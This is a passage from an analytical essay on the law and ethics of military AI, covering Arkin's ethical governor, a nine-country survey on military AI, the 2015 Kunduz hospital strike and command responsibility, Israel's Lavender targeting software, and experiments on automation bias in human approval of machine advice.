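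The governor stores lasting rules, such as those from the law of war, separately from the rules for a particular mission. According to Heller, changing the lasting rules requires two-key permission. That would make it harder for one angry officer to remove the protection of hospitals, although two officers who agreed could still do it.

The fourth step needs numbers that the law does not supply. In *Collateral kids*, Provost and Wijenayake argue that harm to a child should count for more than harm to an adult when attackers judge proportionality. Suppose an attack is likely to kill three adult bystanders and two children, and the governor's limit is six. If everyone counts equally, the total is five and the attack can go ahead, but if each child counts double, the total is seven and the governor blocks it. Someone has to choose the weight and the limit, and the software cannot show that those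 choices are good ones.

### Running the girl through the governor

The result for Scharre's scout depends on the governor's information and rules. In each case below, the rules include one against attacking civilians who are not taking part in the fighting.

| What the software has recognised | Mission rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A child with goats, apparently whistling | Attack enemy scouts | Blocks the attack, because nothing shows that she is a scout |
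| A child reporting to the Taliban by radio | Attack enemy scouts | Allows the attack, as no bystanders are nearby |
| A child reporting to the Taliban by radio | Attack armed fighters | Blocks the attack, because no obligation covers her |
| A child reporting to the Taliban by radio | Attack enemy scouts, but never small children | Blocks the attack, because a rule forbids it |

Scharre's prediction comes true only in the second row. There the governor works exactly as its designer intended, and the result is terrible.

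The governor also depends on other software to distinguish a radio from a whistle, work out whom the girl is talking to, interpret what she is saying and estimate her age. That software must also detect when she stops scouting, because her protection then returns unless she belongs to the armed group as a regular fighter. If any of these steps fails, the governor may apply its rules to a false description of the scene, even if the rules themselves are perfect.

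The rule in the last row works only because someone thought about child scouts beforehand. The person who wrote it made the moral judgement, perhaps months earlier in an office. That person has more time than a sniper and is not under fire, but has to imagine the girl instead of seeing her.

A rule about small children also creates problems. The Taliban could respond by sending more children, although they could exploit soldiers' restraint in the same way. If the software misjudged ages, the rule might protect a short adult with a machine gun. The programmer could add an exception for anyone who is shooting, but each exception requires another judgement, such as what to do about a child carrying ammunition or wearing a suicide vest.

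The governor has fewer choices than the Rangers did. It can approve, block or adjust an attack, but other software would have to generate the options of catching the girl, searching her or moving to a better hiding place. However, a robot could let her go without risking a soldier's life.

### What Arkin tested, and what came later

Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a simulated drone. One scenario was based on a 2006 incident in which American forces held their fire on a large group of Taliban gathered in an Afghan cemetery. The prototype blocked the attack because it had a rule protecting cemeteries.

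The simulation supplied the identity of whatever the program detected, so the test did not cover identification, which is the hardest part. The test showed that the program was correct in Parnas's sense, meaning that it did what its specification required, but it could not show that the program would be reliable on a real mountainside, where the same sound might come from a whistle or a radio.

More recent work has focused on measuring how well machines handle such decisions. In 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called ASIMOV to develop measures of how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Tests of legal knowledge, such as ARMOR 2025 and WARBENCH, could help an army choose a language model for a new kind of governor.

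A language model could improve on Arkin's design by rejecting an attack on the girl even if nobody had written a rule about children. But it would be harder to predict than a short list of rules, and it might reject an attack on one occasion and approve an identical one on the next. One sensible arrangement would keep Arkin's fixed rules and let the model block attacks but never authorise them. Its mistakes would then make the army miss some lawful targets, but would not add any deaths among people the rules already protect. An army under heavy attack might find these missed targets unacceptable and switch the model off.

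### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people's views on military AI. The polling company Ipsos ran it online between January and March 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, Taiwan and China. The researchers registered their plans in advance.

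Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The other three were finding targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also said how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

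The automatic defence system came last in all nine countries. China had the highest average across the six uses, at 5.39. The table gives average answers for the other eight countries.

| Country | AI studies satellite images to find supply routes | AI finds targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
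|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Only British respondents rated the defence system below 4, the middle of the scale. Yet in all eight countries people agreed strongly that machines should never decide on life and death without human control. Taken literally, that principle rules out the defence system. Some respondents may have made an exception for defence, or imagined the system shooting at tanks rather than people. Others may not have noticed the conflict.

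Jungherr and colleagues found that the attitude that best predicted support was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy or making government planning more efficient. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses. Hawkish views on military force came next, at 0.17. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with overall support. It predicted lower ratings for the automatic defence system, but belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor of those ratings.

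Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their country should not leave such a dangerous technology to its rivals, but a survey taken at a single time cannot test this explanation.

The survey also left out countries with recent experience of these weapons, such as Ukraine, Russia and Israel. Many respondents gave no opinion, and in France about a third did not rate the defence system. The question about that system described enemy units on a battlefield, the easiest moral case. A question about a weapon searching a village might well have produced much lower ratings.

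Public opinion can matter legally and politically. Under Additional Protocol I, people in cases the treaty does not cover are still protected by principles that include "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite this phrase. Democratic governments also have political reasons to care what voters will accept.

But a survey cannot show whether a killing is right. The respondents' ratings depended more on how useful they thought AI was than on their moral views about autonomous weapons, and whether AI will help the economy has no bearing on whether anyone may shoot a five-year-old. Even if the respondents had been asked directly about the girl and most had approved of shooting her, their approval would not have given the Rangers a good reason to do it.

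## The Kunduz hospital strike of 2015: who answers for a subordinate and for a machine

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a human subordinate, unlike a machine, can question a bad order before carrying it out and be tried in court afterwards. On 3 October 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The crew repeatedly questioned what they were looking at and what they should do, but fired anyway. The US military responded with administrative discipline, and nobody stood trial.

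### An hour over the wrong building

The Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people, on 28 September. Two days later, American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and occupied the provincial police chief's compound. They had expected to stay for 24 hours but were still there on the night of 2 October, after repeated attacks and almost four days with little rest.

An Afghan unit planned to capture an Afghan intelligence service building that night. The building was about 500 metres from the police compound, and the Americans believed the Taliban held it. An AC-130, a large aircraft that circles over its target and fires guns from one side, arrived to support the operation.

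U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) traces the mistake to a long series of failures. The aircraft took off 69 minutes early because the ground force was under attack, so the crew missed their briefing and carried no map of protected sites. Headquarters emailed them the hospital's location, but the aircraft's data link failed before the message arrived, and nobody checked that they had it. The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email.

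A threat from the ground then drove the aircraft into a more distant orbit, which made its sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the camera pointed at an open field. They searched nearby for something that looked more like a target and settled on a large complex 300 metres away, which was the hospital.

The crew had 68 minutes to study the hospital before they fired. They saw nine people walking around but could not make out any weapons. They opened fire at 02:08 and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. MSF staff began phoning American officers at 02:19. Headquarters first had to work out who was attacking the hospital, and then asked the crew about their target without ordering them to stop. The firing ended at 02:38, according to the aircraft's recordings, although MSF thought the strike had lasted about an hour.

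### What the crew asked

The commander on the ground spoke to the aircraft's crew through a controller, a soldier trained to direct air strikes. Neither could see the hospital or the intended target, and they did not tell the crew this. They relied on coordinates and descriptions that their Afghan allies gave them through an interpreter.

| The crew's doubt | The answer | The facts |
|---|---|---|
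| The coordinates lead to a field. Is the large complex 300 metres away the target? | Yes, after 15 seconds | Nobody on the ground could see which complex the crew meant |
| The coordinates now lead to a different compound. Is the first one right? | The navigator says "Copy" and asks the controller for a description | The second compound was the intended target |
| Which side is the arched gate on? | The north | The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, and the intelligence building did not |
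| What does "soften the target" mean? | Destroy anything that might hinder the Afghan unit | The ground commander had no authority to order such an attack |
| Which rules of engagement apply? | Those for defending friendly forces | The Afghan unit was nine kilometres away, and nobody was attacking it |
| Is the T-shaped building the one to strike? | Yes, the crew are "clear to engage" | It was the main hospital building |

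The aircraft's television camera operator came closest to preventing the strike. After the aircraft moved back over the city, he entered the coordinates again and saw the intelligence building. He told the crew he wanted to be completely sure they had the right compound "before we start declaring people hostile".

But the navigator told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field. He did not mention that they now led to a different compound, although that might have exposed the mistake. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which would have fitted much of urban Afghanistan. The hospital happened to have a gate on the correct side. The crew's questions had made them more confident but no better informed, and one of them later wrote that they then knew "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the target.

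After that, the crew asked mostly about how to attack and what the commander wanted, and less about whether they had the right place. The camera operator complained that the controller was "being very vague". Another crew member asked whether anybody at the complex was carrying anything and was told that nobody seemed to be, but the navigator never passed this on. When the controller said that the attack was in defence of friendly forces, the crew could see on their own screens that the Afghan convoy was still near the airfield and in no danger, but none of them refused to fire.

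Software might have avoided some of these mistakes. A programmed check could have forbidden an attack on anything 300 metres from the given coordinates, and a no-strike list already stored on board would not have had to arrive by email. But software that worked perfectly would still have attacked the intelligence building, and nobody had established whether there were civilians inside. The crew at least noticed that the order was vague, whereas an autonomous weapon would have received the commander's vague intention as a precise location, with no sign that anything was unclear.

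The crew's doubts did not stop the attack because the crew had no independent way to settle them. They put every question to people who knew less about the scene than they did. A rule requiring the crew to read out the target building's coordinates and wait for somebody to check them against the no-strike list would probably have saved the hospital. One of the crew radioed the coordinates to headquarters a minute before the attack, but nobody there acknowledged them and the crew did not wait.

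### The deaths and the discipline

The American investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF counted the same number of deaths in its first review, which drew on 60 debriefings of employees. The dead included 13 staff, ten patients and seven people not yet identified. MSF (2016) later raised the total to 42, including 14 staff.

Three days before the strike, half of the hospital's 130 patients were Taliban fighters. Their presence did not make the hospital a lawful target, because the law protects wounded fighters and the hospitals that treat them. MSF reported that patients and visitors had respected its ban on weapons, and the investigators found no specific intelligence confirming that the Taliban were using the hospital as a base.

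Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", but acknowledged that MSF did not know what the crew had seen. The investigators concluded that neither the crew nor the ground force knew the building was a hospital, but found that both the ground commander and the aircraft's commander had failed to distinguish civilians from fighters. They also found that the ground commander had wilfully broken the rules of engagement, and did not believe his claim that he thought the convoy was under fire near the target.

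According to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region, investigators identified 16 people, including a general, whose conduct might deserve discipline. Senior officers suspended some of them, removed one from command, issued reprimands, and ordered counselling and retraining. They did not treat the strike as a war crime, because they reserved that label for intentional attacks on civilians or protected buildings. The UN mission in Afghanistan had said that the strike might be a war crime.

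### Command responsibility with a crew and with a machine

A commander can be guilty of a war crime directly, for instance by ordering an attack on civilians. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine for superiors who did not order a crime but failed to deal with it. In addition to the doctrine's usual requirements, the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) refers to a causal link between the superior's failure and the crime.

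| Element | Kunduz, with a human crew | The same attack by an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The superior had effective control over the subordinate | Yes, since superiors could order the crew to stop | Before launch, by setting limits; afterwards only if there is a working link |
| The subordinate committed a crime or was about to | Not in the US military's view, because the crew made a mistake | No, because software has no criminal intent |
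| The superior knew or should have known | Headquarters had the hospital's coordinates, and MSF phoned during the attack | Depends on what tests and earlier attacks had revealed |
| The superior failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crime | Firing continued for 19 minutes after the first call; discipline followed | The superior can withdraw or repair the weapon but cannot punish it |

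The second element causes the most difficulty. On the American reading of the law, the Kunduz crew's superiors were not guilty under this doctrine, because the crew had not committed a crime. Replacing the crew with a machine would therefore not have changed that result.

It would make a difference if the subordinate attacked a hospital deliberately. Suppose a gunner recognises a hospital and shells it out of hatred, after his colonel ignored two reports that the gunner had done this before. A court could convict the colonel. If the colonel had ignored two reports of a drone attacking hospitals, there would be no subordinate's crime to hold him responsible for, even though he had been just as careless with patients' lives.

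Legislators could solve this by counting the outward act alone, so that a machine's attack on a hospital would qualify whatever its cause. But a superior could then be guilty when nobody had chosen to commit a crime, whereas the doctrine now makes superiors answer for crimes that other people chose to commit. Because "should have known" covers some kinds of carelessness, commanders could go to prison for failing to read a test report.

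The knowledge required of a superior would change too. If a weapon wrongly attacks a protected building once in every 200 missions, a captain who launches it once will very probably hit nothing protected. A general who approves 1,000 missions should expect about five such attacks, and the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent. In a sense the general knows that a hospital or school will be hit, though not which one. The same is true of generals whose air forces rely on human crews for long enough, and the law does not treat them as criminals if they took proper precautions. But a machine's error rate may be recorded in a test report, which makes it much harder to claim ignorance.

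### Four proposed repairs

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a weapon can count as a subordinate. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. It could not communicate with its operators because the plant's network was not connected to the internet. Buchan and Tsagourias reason that soldiers also make independent decisions, and are subordinates because they work within a system through which commanders plan, direct, supervise and correct their actions. A weapon can belong to the same system, although commanders control it by technical means instead of personal authority.

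This is plausible for the first element if control before launch is enough. It is less convincing for a weapon like Stuxnet after release, since a commander who learns that it is damaging the wrong thing may be unable to stop it. In either case, the weapon still lacks a guilty mind.

Buchan and Tsagourias turn to command responsibility because direct liability does not cover every case. At the ICC, prosecutors generally have to show that commanders intended the crime or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who sends an adaptive weapon into a complicated setting may have done neither. Recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, is not enough at the ICC.

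A simpler solution would be to make reckless use of an autonomous weapon a crime in itself. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved toward this in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo and held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A national law could apply the same standard to anyone who launches an autonomous weapon despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk that it will attack civilians. The court would have to examine only the commander's state of mind, so the weapon's lack of intent would not matter. Such a law would apply to the colonel who ignored two reports, but not to one who never opened them, unless it also covered gross negligence.

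*Autonomous weapons systems* (Corn, 2016) starts earlier, with the duty to prepare subordinates. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, calls a soldier an "autonomous" weapon system because no training can cover everything a soldier will meet. Armies may lawfully send soldiers into battle because training and responsible command give good reason to expect them to obey the law. Corn wants armies to field autonomous weapons only if they can establish at least comparable confidence in the weapons.

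Like Thibeau, Corn thinks much of that confidence can come from the setting. He points out that many people condemn landmines but few object to the Phalanx gun, since hardly anything except an incoming missile approaches a warship in a way that triggers the gun.

Corn's approach moves part of the responsibility to people far from the battlefield. A colonel can train a lieutenant for months, but usually receives a weapon after engineers have designed it and officials have approved it. Inadequate testing of the weapon is the closest equivalent to poor training, and those engineers and officials are responsible for it. Kunduz also shows that confidence in people can be misplaced. The crew had flown only one combat mission together, several of them had struggled in training, and officers at every level had been taught the rules of engagement but had difficulty explaining them.

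In *Command Responsibility*, Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine to define meaningful human control. He notes that commanders control operations as a whole, not every pull of a trigger, and that the law holds them responsible on that basis. He therefore argues that a weapon should let its commanders understand and explain to their forces what it can and cannot do, limit at least where and for how long it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected.

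Miller's definition avoids the problem of the missing crime because it sets conditions for using a weapon rather than assigning guilt afterwards. It is also specific enough for engineers to test. However, a weapon could meet all three conditions and still be a bad choice for a particular street. Miller relies on commanders to notice this, and stresses that they must seek reasonably available information and may not accept assurances they should know are unreliable. The ground commander at Kunduz failed to meet this standard when he accepted his allies' account of a building he could not see.

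### Whether anyone is left to blame

Some philosophers think these repairs cannot work, because an autonomous weapon may do something terrible for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes make its own choices, so blaming them seems unfair. The commander could not predict or control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the killing, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

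The argument for a responsibility gap is weakest when applied to the commander. An officer who knows that nobody can predict whether an aircraft will bomb prisoners, and launches it near prisoners anyway, has already done something seriously wrong. The less predictable the weapon, the easier it is to blame the person who used it. Writers such as Schulzke and Schmitt therefore think the military hierarchy can at least partly close the gap.

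Sparrow's argument is stronger for a weapon with an excellent record that fails in a way no test had suggested. There may then be nobody to blame, as when a well-maintained airliner crashes because of a hidden flaw in the metal. Human soldiers also cause blameless deaths, for example when they reasonably mistake a civilian for an attacker, so this gap in responsibility is not unique to machines. It would also be odd to prefer a weapon that killed more people simply because somebody would be at fault for the deaths.

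A more common problem will probably be that many people are each slightly to blame, and each can truthfully say that the harm would have been avoided if someone else had done their job. At Kunduz, one person failed to confirm that an email had arrived, another left out a detail and a third used a vague phrase. An autonomous weapon would add programmers, testers and procurement officials to the list, many of them at private companies outside the chain of command.

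Oimann and Salatino (2025) compare this debate with psychological evidence, some of which suggests that people would accept that a commander is responsible for what a machine does. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and promotions, and mourned the ones that were destroyed. In a study by Kneer and Christen, participants read about a war crime that resembled Sparrow's example. Japanese participants judged the commander equally responsible whether he had sent a human pilot or an autonomous system. German and American participants held him more responsible when he had sent the autonomous system.

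But they still blamed that commander less than they blamed a human pilot who had carried out the attack. The pilot's share of the blame did not pass entirely to the commander, and participants were willing to place some of it on the machine, which blame cannot affect. If the public reacts the same way to a real attack, an army might try to deflect blame by pointing to what the software did.

Oimann and Salatino also discuss experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome. Researchers often measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, which seems shorter to people who acted voluntarily. In experiments with human subordinates, both those who gave orders and those who obeyed them showed a weaker sense of agency. Yet commanders rated their own responsibility higher when they gave orders to a robot than when they gave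 orders to a person.

Oimann and Salatino conclude that command responsibility is sound in theory, and that the troubling evidence about how it works in practice is no reason to abandon it. This seems right, since an officer who does not feel responsible for a massacre may still be responsible for it. The feeling still matters, because people who do not feel that a decision is theirs have less reason to check it. However, a time estimate in a laboratory is weak evidence of whether an officer would check a decision during a battle.

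### Blame, guilt, compensation and learning

People may want several things when they ask who will answer for a machine. Moral blame is the easiest to assign, because it requires no trial and many people can share it. It can fall on a commander who chose a bad setting for the weapon or on an official who approved the weapon without enough testing.

Criminal guilt is rightly harder to establish, because a conviction can send someone to prison. It should usually depend on what the accused intended, knew or recklessly ignored. No court convicted anyone after a human crew destroyed the hospital at Kunduz, so a lack of convictions after an autonomous weapon destroyed a hospital would not prove that the law had a gap.

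A state can be liable even if no individual is found guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but states are also responsible under general international law for what their armed forces do. Replacing the crew with a machine changes little about this responsibility, because the state still chose to use the weapon. It is hard, however, for victims to find a court that will hear them. After Kunduz, the United States offered condolence payments, which armies typically make without accepting legal liability.

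Learning from a mistake requires a truthful account of what happened. Within a month of the strike, the American headquarters in Afghanistan had changed its planning procedures to include the no-strike list, and the investigation led to recommendations to review every strike on a building and prepare for failed communications. The threat of punishment can make a truthful account harder to get, because people who fear it have a reason to hide their mistakes.

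Engineers need evidence of what went wrong before they can correct a weapon's faults. The investigators of the Kunduz strike had the AC-130's video, recordings of the crew's conversations and interviews with more than 65 witnesses. They could also ask the crew why a gate on the north side had made them so sure of the target. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any recording it has not already transmitted. Even if the recording survives, it may show only that the software's confidence in the target rose just before the attack, and not why.

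## Targets proposed by software in Gaza, and experiments on human approval

The crew over Kunduz picked the wrong building themselves, but armies increasingly use software to propose targets for a person to approve or reject. These systems are decision aids rather than autonomous weapons, because they do not launch attacks and a person must approve each strike. That approval protects people only if the person giving it can recognise a bad proposal and stop it.

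### How Lavender worked

The best-known example is Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

Engineers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The software learned which features these people shared and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's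 score. Civilians often change both address and phone number in a war, because they flee their homes and lose their phones.

At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. The number depended on the score the army chose as its threshold. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined Hamas operatives more broadly, the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

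About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 had no link to Hamas. This estimate is rough, because lowering the threshold would probably have raised the error rate. A person with links to Hamas is also not necessarily a fighter. One source said that some civil defence workers were labelled as Hamas operatives in the data used to train Lavender, so the software could mark civilians even when it matched its training labels.

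B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups had no female fighters. This check would catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. Suppose 10 of every 100 names were wrong and 3 of those 10 were women. Removing the women would raise the list's accuracy only from 90 to about 93 per cent.

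B. defended the statistical approach, saying that a machine was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgement. But neither investigation reports how often analysts made mistakes without Lavender, which is needed to assess the argument.

Even a perfect check of identity would not have changed the army's limit on civilian deaths or its choice of when and where to strike. Two of the officers said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and it often bombed these men at home at night. Lavender did not set that limit, which would allow 1,500 to 2,000 civilian deaths in 100 such strikes, while a 10 per cent error rate would mean 10 wrongly chosen targets. +972 Magazine's follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, stressed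 that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza, and experts interviewed for it blamed the destruction on human decisions.

### The army's denial and later reporting

The Israeli army rejected these claims. It told +972 Magazine that the systems were merely tools to assist officers, denied having a list of people to kill, and said that an analyst had to verify each target independently. In a response quoted in an article archived by the AI Incident Database, the army also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

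Later reporting has confirmed that Lavender existed and gave people scores, but has not settled how carefully analysts checked the results. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems, who said vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. The army replied that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and an intelligence official said an officer had to sign off on every recommendation.

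*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's article and concludes that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much certainty commanders demanded. The article only partly supports this. The three minutes it reports is nine times as long as 20 seconds, but it also reports strikes without corroboration, which +972's sources described too. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) again reported a 20-second review, for targets that the army considered urgent, and confidence levels as low as 80 per cent.

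*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify any of these accounts without access to the army's systems. Practice probably varied, with some analysts working for hours on a target and others barely looking.

People further up the chain of command had less information. According to the Post, an analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from software or from a person. One soldier's unit also used a simple program to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings. It compared the number of phones connected to a nearby mast with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The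 method missed small children and anyone whose phone was off, which the green light did not show.

### Faster targeting in the war against Iran

The United States uses a decision aid called the Maven Smart System, which analyses images and combines them with other data to identify targets. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite Bloomberg's reporting that US Central Command relied heavily on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

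Commanders could use the time they save to study each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Having 20 people do the work of 2,000 also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a preliminary investigation found the United States at fault for a strike on a school in Iran. Democrats asked the Pentagon about the role of AI in the strike. The finding of fault does not by itself show that software proposed the school as a target, or that anyone ignored a warning.

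### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Reports from wars rarely show how often approvers catch a mistake. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they know the right answers. They look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described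 the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it. The thoroughly tested human analyst was more persuasive than any other adviser, human or AI.

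Changing an answer to follow an adviser is not always a sign of excessive trust, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by doing so. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, although they had no time limit and nothing was hidden. Guessing would have given them an average of 2.5.

### West Point cadets

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 original participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the civilians 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

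These results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and they did so three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. Relying more on tested advisers would be a good habit with real equipment, but in this experiment the description did not predict accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random.

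They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of rounds analysed is almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser.

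### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. The researchers reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

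| | University volunteers (135) | Online volunteers (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before hearing the robot | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online volunteers were right less often than if they had tossed a coin. Their first answers had usually been right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained by giving way to its random advice. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes.

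The robot's appearance made little difference. People followed a life-sized humanoid about as often as the same robot on a screen. They followed a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box almost as often as one that talked. People's confidence in their own answers seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had been 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it.

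All the advisers were machines, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have resisted a human who contradicted them at random. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human advisers. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war.

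When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, 49 per cent of cadets advised by a robot and 48 per cent of those advised by a person changed their choice. The study therefore gives little reason to think that machines are uniquely persuasive. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their minds changed them again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

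### From volunteers to trained crews

These percentages do not apply to real targeting. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to military procedures for identifying threats. Trained analysts know the subject, can often look things up and have more reason to be careful than someone filling in an online survey.

Approving real targets is harder than the experimental task in other ways too. Volunteers made ten or a dozen decisions, while B. approved dozens of targets every day under pressure to produce more. Real software is also usually right, and a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Hawley saw the same problem in Patriot crews, and their training had made it worse.

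Kahn and colleagues describe their study, whose participants were students, as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In all four studies the researchers fixed or randomised the advice, so none shows how experienced officers would respond to a language model that generates arguments for its advice and answers their questions. The finding most likely to apply to those officers is that people who are unsure and have nothing to check the advice against tend to follow whoever seems competent.

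### When software interprets the evidence

Davidovic is concerned with people who see only what software has selected for them, unlike the participants in these experiments, who saw the aircraft or the images themselves. She writes about agentic AI, which is software that plans and carries out several steps by itself. In the systems she discusses, a language model receives a goal in plain words, breaks it into smaller tasks, uses other programs and sensors to carry them out, and repeats this until it determines that the goal has been met.

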